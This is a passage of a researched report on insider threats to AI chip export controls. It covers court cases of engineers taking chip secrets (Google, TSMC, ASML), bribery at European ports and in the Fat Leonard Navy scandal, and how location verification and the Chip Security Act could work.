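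Some officials knew enough to warn each other, and Rubio supervised the drafting of the classified memo in spring 2026, before Trump's trip to China in May, according to the Journal. The administration initially left Jensen Huang off the trip, but he joined Air Force One in Alaska and was in Beijing when Alice Huang asked about a job. Trump later said he might have seen the memo but did not recall it, and that "it didn't make much of an impact on me".

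The government has not explained why nobody warned Huang. A briefing might have revealed that US agencies were intercepting communications, or Huang might have told Alice Huang about it while her former company was under criminal investigation. Officials who disagreed about the evidence may have hesitated to accuse her. If investigators wondered whether Huang himself was involved, they had reason to watch him for longer. These are plausible reasons for delay, but each month without a warning left Nvidia exposed to the risk that worried the officials.

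Officials could have given Huang a useful warning without naming her. They could have told him that Chinese intelligence was likely to be interested in him, and advised him to leave his usual devices at home and report close contacts with customers' executives. This would have disclosed little about the evidence, and the advice would have been sound even if the suspicion about her was wrong.

The missing briefing does not fully explain Huang's conduct. He told senators that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", and the New York Times reported on the US inquiry in October 2025. Even without secret intelligence, he could have seen that a close relationship with the person running a customer under investigation was a conflict of interest.

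It was also unclear who was responsible for export compliance inside Nvidia. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had named Teter as the person in charge, and that Teter had then said it "really wasn't him". Teter eventually confronted Huang about the affair and urged the board to act, but by then the relationship had become a public scandal or was about to. Nvidia has since said it will hire a chief compliance officer who reports to both Huang and the board. Reporting to the board matters because an officer who answered only to Huang would need his permission to investigate him.

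## Engineers who carry hardware knowledge abroad: the Ding, ASML and TSMC cases

Export controls cover knowledge as well as hardware, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips may learn to make its own. BIS defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so emailing a chip design to Shanghai can require a licence. The insiders here are mostly engineers, who need this information to do their jobs. Courts have convicted engineers who worked for Google, the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, in cases involving, respectively, start-ups in China, a contact in Russia and a Japanese supplier.

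### Deemed exports

BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's own country. This is called a deemed export. Showing someone a drawing or explaining it in a meeting counts as a release. If a chip company in California would need a licence to send a design to China, it may also need one before an employee who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa opens the file at her desk.

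The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to people with refugee status or asylum. In October 2023, BIS revised its licence requirements for advanced chips and exempted deemed exports from them, but older controls on semiconductor technology still apply.

Someone licensed to see the information can still copy it, so prosecutors often rely on trade secret law. This law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

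### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He became a US permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, so Google did not need a deemed export licence to show him the files he later stole. His job was to make graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently in Google's data centres, which gave him authorised access to information about the hardware and its management software.

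Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets themselves filled more than 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

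Some of the files described Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a chip the company designed to train and run AI models, which reduces its dependence on Nvidia. Others covered a network card that moves data quickly between computers, machines built around graphics chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival with these files would still have to make or buy the chips, but it might avoid some expensive mistakes in connecting them.

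While still at Google, Ding also worked with two Chinese companies without telling his employer. In June 2022, a start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He spent the following winter in China and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. In one document, Zhisuan cited its experience with a Google platform of 10,000 chips and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

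In late 2023 Ding applied to a talent plan in Shanghai. Talent plans are government programmes that offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to attract experts from abroad. Many governments recruit scientists, and applying is not in itself a crime, but US officials worry that some Chinese plans reward people for bringing an employer's secrets with them. His application said that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to "the international level".

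### How Google found out

Google limited these files to staff who needed them, including Ding, and logged transfers out of its network. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that Ding evaded the monitoring by pasting text into new documents, which removed the information identifying it as Google's.

Google noticed a smaller set of uploads that Ding made from China on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him six days later, he said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had searched his accounts and permanently deleted everything. According to the indictment, he didn't mention the earlier uploads or either Chinese company.

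The statement had the same weakness as a false end-user statement, because only the person under suspicion vouched for it. Google searched Ding's full network history only on 29 December, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China. Less than two weeks before resigning, and after promising that he had deleted everything, he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. A search of the logs on 8 December would probably have exposed the earlier uploads before that download.

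Google's investigators also checked camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed that a colleague, whom Mint describes as an intern, had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that the government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone in Beijing had instructed Ding.

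The difficulty was that prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in April 2023, but their evidence of plans to work with state-controlled bodies came mostly from that autumn, and the talent plan application was later still. Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably find he had the plan from the start. They also argued that his download in December was part of the same crime, which would have put the theft much closer in time to the evidence of intent. Chhabria said they had not presented that theory to the jury.

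On 20 August, Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions and upheld his seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling leaves open whether Ding hoped by the end of 2023 to benefit the Chinese government.

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500.

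The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both accounts could be true if the affiliate never paid, or if MiraclePlus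 does not count an affiliate's deal as its own. China's commerce ministry opposed the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming was an engineer who worked on production yields at TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Taiwanese case began after he left to join the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary. Tokyo Electron is a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. It wanted TSMC to choose its etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon, for mass production with the new 2-nanometre process.

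Chen no longer had access to TSMC's confidential files, so from August 2023 to June 2025 he got them from former colleagues who still worked there and were willing to help him. He photographed their laptop screens or received photographs from them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak*. They met in a TSMC conference room, a bar and the colleagues' homes. The files helped Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its machines.

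TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them to the authorities in July 2025. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* describes the case as Taiwan's first use of its National Security Act against corporate espionage in the chip industry. The court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026, with the following sentences, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026):

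| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron employee | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Company | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended |

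Tokyo Electron's subsidiary admitted the offence, settled with TSMC and did not appeal, according to UDN. To keep its fine suspended, it must pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, which together equal the fine. Chen Li-ming, Chen Wei-chieh and Lu appealed. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the two former TSMC engineers' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final.

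### ASML and NXP

In July 2025, a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for breaking sanctions on Russia. He had worked for ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and for NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. The court found that he had passed information from the companies to a contact in Russia and advised on setting up a chip production line. He admitted copying files but contested the charges. An appeal court may have since reviewed the sentence.

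The prosecutors' task was easier than in the Ding case because sanctions law required them to show that prohibited technical help went to Russia, but not that the defendant meant to benefit the Russian government.

### Spies, state incentives and private gain

The Dutch case is the closest of the three to one directed by an intelligence service. Before the trial, the press reported that the engineer was suspected of contact with the FSB, Russia's security service. But his conviction for breaking sanctions does not establish that the FSB directed him.

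Nobody has shown that an intelligence service directed Ding. He applied for a state incentive about a year and a half after his first upload, so the application cannot explain why he started uploading files. He may have expected official support for a company like his, since China's policy of promoting AI was public.

Private gain is the best-supported motive for Ding. He started uploading files about three weeks before the first emails about the Rongshu job that the indictment mentions, and he then founded Zhisuan, whose main selling point was his experience at Google. Zhisuan hoped to sell to government agencies and universities, as a company in many countries might. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

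A Taiwanese court found that Chen Li-ming acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. He wanted his new employer to win orders. The case involved no hostile state, but his sentence was ten times as long as Ding's, partly because Taiwan gives special legal protection to technology it considers vital to the country.

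Employers would respond differently to each of these motives. A briefing on foreign intelligence might have helped the ASML engineer's colleagues recognise an approach, but it might not have alerted Wu and Ko, who were dealing with a former workmate from a familiar supplier. Google could have asked Ding to declare outside jobs, though he took conflicting ones despite having agreed in his contract not to.

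### Are insiders the most damaging channel?

The Ding, ASML and TSMC cases provide little evidence of how much the recipients gained, so they do little to test whether insiders do more damage than hackers or smugglers, as security specialists often say. The claim is plausible, because an engineer knows which files matter and can explain them to the recipient.

At Ding's trial, the prosecution's experts said Google's information was extremely valuable, while a defence expert said it would not let anyone replicate Google's technology and had minimal value to competitors. Ding's lawyer told jurors about the files that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). The jury agreed with prosecutors that the files were trade secrets, but it did not have to decide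 whether they had helped a Chinese company build anything. Zhisuan is now defunct.

The damage to TSMC also seems to have been limited. The court noted that the secrets had reached no third party other than Tokyo Electron, which needed the information to sell machines to TSMC. In the Dutch case, the knowledge may have helped Russian engineers, but they would still need production equipment that sanctions make hard to buy.

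Other channels can be at least as damaging. Hackers spent more than two years inside NXP's network from late 2017 and took chip designs, according to Dutch press reports from 2023, although NXP said it suffered no material damage. Companies can also hire people for their knowledge. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, hired a former senior TSMC researcher as joint chief executive in 2017 and began making 14-nanometre chips about two years later. Much of what such a person knows is skill and experience, which they can use without taking any files. Hardware can be put to use sooner. The servers in the Super Micro case, if they arrived as alleged, could have been used to train models within weeks.

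The known cases may understate the harm, because companies may keep thefts quiet, stolen knowledge can take years to appear in a product, and the most skilful thieves may never be caught. But companies can hide hacks too. To rank insider theft against hacking, researchers would need to compare what recipients built with the stolen information to what they could have built without it, and no public evidence from these cases allows that.

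### Suspicion based on nationality

In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360, but he allowed the case to go ahead. After the trial, he rejected a claim by Ding's lawyers that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand despite having openly questioned the government's motives, which is some reassurance that the evidence of theft was sound but does not resolve his doubt about how prosecutors choose their cases.

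In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes linked to China. Civil rights groups and scientists said it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent, and several prosecutions of academics collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then led its national security division, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. He also said the threat from the Chinese government was real and prosecutions would continue.

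Employers can make a similar mistake by applying the deemed export rule based on birthplace. The rule depends on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so BIS treats a Chinese-born engineer who became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. The rule doesn't justify refusing to hire her because of her birthplace, and doing so may break discrimination law. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export compliance checks that discriminated against non-citizens.

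People who favour closer scrutiny by nationality reply that foreign governments also recruit this way. Chinese talent plans target researchers of Chinese origin, and an authoritarian government can threaten an employee's relatives at home. These are good reasons to offer such employees advice and a safe way to report pressure, but weaker reasons to monitor them more closely than their colleagues. Extra checks on Chinese citizens at TSMC would have missed a leak from Taiwanese engineers to a Japanese supplier. A review of unusual file access could cover everyone who can open the files.

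## Bribed officials and system operators: container ports and the US Navy

The people charged with diverting AI servers have come from business, not government. General searches of the public record found no official accused of taking a bribe over AI hardware. There was no separate search for cases involving licensing officers or the officials who do end-use checks, so a little-publicised case may exist.

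In the closest recent case, Justice Department prosecutors allege that Kevin Seto, a US customs officer, took bribes from Hiu Kit David Chong and others in return for confidential law enforcement and immigration information, and for special treatment of travellers at New York's JFK airport. The alleged favours did not involve AI hardware, but Seto's agency also inspects exports.

Smugglers may have had little reason to bribe officials. Sales to Malaysia needed no licence before November 2026, so there was no licensing officer to bribe. The people accused of staging dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer would have had little need for them if they had bribed him. The November rule gives smugglers more reason to bribe officials because many more sales now need official approval.

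Bribery can also stay hidden for years, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that officials are honest. Two older records, from European container ports and the US Navy, show what corrupt staff can do inside a tracking and inspection system.

### Release codes at Antwerp and Rotterdam

A container terminal records where each container is and who is due to collect it. At Antwerp and Rotterdam, a lorry driver used to need a release code, or PIN code, to take one away. The shipping line issued the code after the importer had paid, and the importer passed it to a haulage company. The terminal accepted the right code as proof that the driver was entitled to the container, whoever he was.

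*Criminal Networks in EU Ports* (2023), by Europol, the EU's police agency, and several large ports, describes how drug traffickers exploited this system. They hid cocaine in a legitimate importer's container. Someone at a shipping line, freight forwarder or terminal who could see the release code then sold it to the traffickers, whose driver collected the container before the importer's driver arrived.

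Europol estimated that over a few years traffickers had used stolen codes to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam. At a wholesale price of about €30,000 a kilogram, that would be worth €6 billion. EU ports handle around 90 million containers a year, and authorities inspect only 2 to 10 per cent of them.

The older method was to break into the container inside the port and carry the drugs out. That could require a crane driver to put the container somewhere accessible, a guard to ignore the break-in and a team to remove the drugs. With a stolen code, traffickers could need only one corrupt employee, who never had to go near the drugs.

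In Belgian and Dutch court cases and press reports, the payment for a code or for moving a container is tens of thousands of euros, and sometimes more than €100,000. Many of these figures come from encrypted messages that police intercepted in 2020 and 2021, and some may be offers that were never paid in full. A payment of €100,000 is about a third of one per cent of the wholesale value of a tonne of cocaine.

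A Rotterdam court sentenced a Dutch customs officer, Gerrit G., to 14 years in prison at first instance for helping cocaine shipments through the port. His job included selecting containers for inspection, so he could protect a shipment by not selecting it.

The terminal's tracking worked correctly while traffickers used a stolen code to take a container. Its records gave the container's true position, the code was genuine, and the computer logged the lorry's departure. More precise tracking would only have helped the corrupt employee tell the traffickers when to send their driver. An accurate tracking system can help anyone who holds a valid credential (a code, password or key that the system accepts as proof of permission).

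Both ports have since moved away from codes that anyone can use. Under Antwerp's Certified Pick up and Rotterdam's Secure Chain, each company passes the right to collect a container to the next company by name, so a copied code is no longer enough. A corrupt employee at an authorised company could still name the wrong haulier, but the system would record which company had done so.

Secure handovers do not help if an outsider can act as an employee. Dutch courts convicted a hacker who got into an Antwerp terminal's network after a worker there plugged in a USB stick containing malware.

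### What Leonard Francis bought from Navy officers

Leonard Glenn Francis, a Malaysian businessman known as "Fat Leonard", ran Glenn Defense Marine Asia. The Singapore-based company supplied US Navy ships with food, fuel, tugboats and sewage disposal at Asian ports. In 2015 he admitted to a decade-long conspiracy involving "scores" of Navy officials, according to the Justice Department's *Malaysian Defense Contractor Leonard Francis Pleads Guilty To Corruption Conspiracy*.

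Leonard Glenn Francis's company gave Navy staff more than $500,000 in cash. It also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars each on travel, meals, luxury gifts and prostitutes, according to the Justice Department's *Leonard Glenn Francis Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Massive Bribery*. In return, Navy staff argued for his company when contracts came up and gave him details of competitors' bids and classified information about port visits.

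Prosecutors said commanders redirected ships to ports that Francis controlled, where he could overcharge the Navy (Associated Press, *Judge dismisses felony convictions of 5 former military officers*, 2024). KPBS's *More felony convictions overturned as 'Fat Leonard' case unravels* (2024) reports that officers under his influence also approved fake invoices. Francis pleaded guilty to defrauding the Navy of at least $35 million, about 70 times the $500,000 in cash bribes.

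Many of these favours looked like ordinary work. A fleet has to choose which ports to visit, and an officer may honestly prefer one contractor to another. A bribed licensing officer could hide favours in the same way, since approving a doubtful buyer can pass for a reasonable judgement based on the paperwork.

Francis corrupted people at different ranks. Captain Daniel Dusek received 46 months in prison for giving Francis classified information, according to the Justice Department's *Highest-Ranking Navy Official Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison for Accepting Bribes* (2016). Daniel Layug, a petty officer, received 27 months. Paul Simpkins, a civilian who had overseen contracting in Singapore, also pleaded guilty.

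### The investigator who passed on case files

Francis also had a source inside the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), which was investigating the company's bills. The source was John Beliveau, a supervisory special agent. Colleagues in Singapore entered reports on witnesses and wiretaps in an internal database, and Beliveau, who sat nearby, passed the information to Francis, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016).

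Beliveau admitted that he regularly searched NCIS databases for Francis and his company. The Justice Department's *Former NCIS Supervisory Special Agent Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison* (2016) says the reports he copied identified cooperating witnesses and described their testimony. The reports also revealed which bills the investigators doubted, which email accounts they had obtained and what they planned to do next. Fox News reports that there were hundreds of files.

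With this information, Francis could prepare answers before he was questioned. In July 2011, Beliveau advised him on how to respond to an investigation into a fraudulent claim for docking fees in Thailand. The leaks also endangered witnesses, who had cooperated believing that NCIS would protect their identities.

Beliveau received envelopes of cash on at least five occasions, as well as travel, entertainment and prostitutes. In April 2012 he complained that Francis was paying him too little and wrote, "I can be your best friend or your worst enemy." Bribed insiders gain power over the person paying them, because either can expose the other.

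He kept his access to files after his posting in Singapore ended. The Justice Department's *NCIS Agent Pleads Guilty in International Navy Bribery Scandal* says he continued leaking for more than a year after he moved to Quantico, Virginia. He may have had legitimate reasons to read some old files, but an agent in Virginia who kept searching for one contractor in Singapore should have had to explain why.

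Once the authorities learned about the leaks, they tracked Beliveau as he took information from the investigation and passed it on. They arrested Francis in September 2013, when he came to San Diego to meet Navy leaders, and arrested Beliveau in Virginia the same day. Beliveau pleaded guilty that December, and in 2016 Judge Janis Sammartino sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

### Convictions that courts later reversed

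Prosecutors charged 33 people in the scandal, and 22 pleaded guilty, including 17 Navy officials, according to a Wikipedia summary in Omni's *Bedragaren ”Fat Leonard” vill bli benådad av Trump*. Some of the best-known convictions have since been overturned because of prosecutors' mistakes and misconduct.

In 2022 a jury convicted four former Navy officers, David Newland, James Dolan, David Lausman and Mario Herrera. That year Judge Sammartino ruled that the former lead prosecutor had committed "flagrant misconduct" by withholding information from the defence. In September 2023 she threw out their felony convictions and let each man plead guilty to a misdemeanour with a $100 fine, The Independent reports.

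In May 2024 the court threw out five more felony convictions, this time at the government's request. The five men had together admitted taking almost $400,000 in bribes. Four of them, Enrico DeGuzman, Donald Hornbeck, Jose Luis Sanchez and Robert Gorsuch, pleaded guilty to unauthorised disclosure of information and were fined $100 each. Prosecutors dropped the case against the fifth, Stephen Shedd, who had testified against the officers convicted in 2022.

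None of these nine reversals was a finding of innocence. Prosecutors said in their filings that the dismissals did not mean the five men were innocent of the crimes. Sammartino left their original guilty pleas on the record and said in court, "Nothing is saying these men are not guilty." But the four officers convicted by the jury had made no such admission, so it would be wrong to keep citing their felony convictions as proof of bribery.

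The reversals did not include Beliveau or Francis. Francis cut off his ankle monitor and fled to Venezuela in 2022, weeks before his sentencing. After his return, he was sentenced to 15 years in November 2024, and an appeal court rejected his challenge in December 2025. In September 2026 he was still hoping for a presidential pardon, according to *‘Fat Leonard’ Corrupted The Navy. Will Trump Pardon Him?* (Downey, 2026).

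Retired Rear Admiral Bruce Loveless was one of the accused who were never convicted. The jury in the 2022 trial could not reach a verdict on him, and prosecutors then dropped his case. In *Enduring the Storm*, Loveless recalls that the Navy suspended him and removed his security access within hours of a meeting with investigators in 2013. He was arrested more than three years later.

His account gives only his side, but it shows how a long investigation can harm someone whom no court finds guilty. An export control agency that suspended one of its few inspectors abroad over a false accusation could also lose most of its checks in that region.

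### How far the comparisons apply to AI hardware

The three systems differ in size and in where the money for bribes comes from:

| | Container ports | US Navy | AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 90 million containers a year in the EU | Ship visits to ports in Asia and the Pacific | Perhaps 14,000 servers smuggled to China in total |
| People worth bribing | Anyone who can see or change a release | Officers, contracting staff and investigators | Licensing staff, customs officers and a few dozen inspectors at most |
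| Value at stake | About €30 million per tonne of cocaine | At least $35 million in overcharging | About $282,000 per H100 server |
| Source of the bribe | Profits from drugs | Inflated bills paid by the Navy | Profits from resale, or possibly a foreign state |

US officials think at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Assuming eight chips per server, a rough estimate is 14,000 smuggled servers.

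Large shipments of AI servers are few enough that a government could in principle check each one more than once, with different people each time. No customs service could open 90 million containers, so the ports' low inspection rate is a poor guide to what is possible for AI hardware. BIS would need far more staff to check every large shipment this way.

When fewer officials do a job, corrupting one is harder but does more damage. A trafficker in Antwerp could approach one shipping clerk after another until someone agreed. A smuggler who expects an end-use check has to win over the particular officer responsible for that country, who may report the approach. But an officer who accepts can do more harm, because each one may carry out dozens of checks a year and often nobody repeats them. Francis spent years cultivating officers whose ships kept returning to his ports. A data-centre company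 that expects several inspections over the life of its servers could be similarly patient.

Smugglers of AI servers could easily pay what port workers reportedly receive. A bribe of €100,000 would have been about 0.5% of the profit that Flying Tiger's owner and general manager allegedly made in the Taiwan case. The price is therefore unlikely to stop smugglers from bribing an official who carries out end-use checks. The official's fear of losing a career and the chance of getting caught are probably stronger deterrents.

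Who pays also affects how investigators might find the bribe. Francis recovered the cost of his bribes by overcharging the Navy, and auditors could compare his bills with normal prices. A buyer of smuggled servers can pay an official through a foreign account, which leaves nothing unusual in his agency's records. A foreign state might pay more than makes commercial sense, although there is no public case of a state bribing an official over AI chips.

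The port comparison probably understates the risk to a chip registry, a record of who owns each chip and where it is. When traffickers take a container, the real importer soon notices and complains. In most of the alleged server cases, the declared buyer took part in the scheme and had no reason to report anything missing. If a registry employee used a valid login to record a false transfer, there might be no victim to notice. However, a false registry entry has to go undetected in every later check on the chip for years, while a stolen release code has to work only once.

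Beliveau's leaks are a closer parallel, because export enforcement also depends on secret case files. BIS officials refused to discuss the Megaspeed investigation with Nvidia's general counsel, but an official who sold such information could tell a suspect which shipments, bank accounts or witnesses the agency had found. A list of buyers under suspicion would probably be worth much more than an inspection date, which site staff often have to know in advance. With the list, a smuggler could move the next order to a new company before BIS acted against the old one.

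## Location checks on chips and the people who could defeat them

Staff who checked servers in the alleged smuggling cases relied on stickers, leases and signed statements, all of which a buyer could fake. Location verification would give them evidence from the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key, and the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that could require such checks on exported AI chips, and Nvidia had said it would make some foreign customers use its own tracking software.

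These checks would still depend on people to protect the keys, sign the firmware (the built-in code that runs a device), operate the servers, keep the records, replace broken parts and visit sites that the software cannot reach. All of these people would be insiders, and some could make a diverted chip look as if it had never moved.

### How a reply time limits distance

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, typically a new random number, over the internet. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the reply took. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because it would contain the wrong number.

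Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the server has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *c* · *t* / 2

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in ordinary optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km by any route, and within 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre.

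Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip declared to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip there takes at least 20 milliseconds by fibre and 13 at the full speed of light. A reply in 6 milliseconds means the chip is at most 900 km away, which rules out China, but a reply in 30 milliseconds does not, because a signal could travel 3,000 km through fibre and back in that time.

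Each extra millisecond of round-trip delay adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance if signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or 150 km if they travel at its speed in a vacuum. The delay can come from a busy network, an indirect cable or the chip's own signing work. It makes the result less precise, but it can't make a distant chip look close. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". He adds that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

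Some systems try to be more precise by converting delays into likely distances, based on how internet traffic usually behaves. A chip owner with an unusually direct connection can exploit this by replying faster than the system expects, which makes the chip appear closer. O'Gara and colleagues recommend taking many measurements from many servers. The system can then draw a circle around each server, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance and returns in about a third of a millisecond.

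An accuracy of 32 km is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one warehouse from another in the same city. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who has it and what they use it for. Someone in China may still be renting a chip that responds promptly from Singapore. A chip in a crate can't respond at all, and the servers in the Taiwan case allegedly left before anyone had installed them where the buyer had promised. A tracking system would therefore have to treat a chip that never starts reporting as a warning sign.

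### Registries, attestation and licences that expire

A location result is useful only if somebody knows where the chip should be. A chip registry could show this if it recorded every sale, move and repair. Regulators could compare the registry with the location results to decide where to investigate and to look for missing chips, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests.

Attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity or state, shows whether the hardware and its firmware are genuine. Nvidia says that in its version, software on the server collects measurements from the graphics processor (GPU), which signs them using a certificate stored on the device. The certificate can be trusted because it traces back to a master certificate that Nvidia controls. The software sends the measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values expected from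 approved firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can run the check daily or on demand. A pass confirms that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but does not show who is using it.

A stricter design would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept renewing a digital licence, which is separate from the export licence that BIS issues. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence permits a fixed amount of computing. A meter in the chip tracks use, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. The licence provider signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored in memory that nobody can alter. Each licence names the one chip it can unlock. It also has a higher serial number than the licence before it, so the chip can reject old licences.

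The meter could count clock cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a 30-day licence would cover about 4.7 quadrillion cycles. If smugglers took the chip to China the day after a renewal, they could run it for only 29 more days if the licence provider discovered the move and refused to renew. Shorter licences would shorten this period, but honest owners would have to renew more often, and a failure at the licence provider could stop legitimate data centres.

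### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro indictment. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls the indictment the decisive trigger. House and Senate leaders later agreed to attach the bill to annual defence legislation. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

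The March text of the Act would let the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", so chips would not necessarily have to respond to timed challenges. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the text at length. Eastland's sources say the bill has changed little on its way into the defence package.

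Companies might also be able to comply through "attestations", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Here the word means a company's own declarations, not signatures from a chip. If Commerce accepts them, the new law will rely partly on the kind of signed promise that buyers allegedly falsified in the Lui and Taiwan cases.

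Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. It would then have until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require any it chose. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, including when they found signs of tampering. The March text also allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported advanced chip's location and end user, which would amount to a registry. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory.

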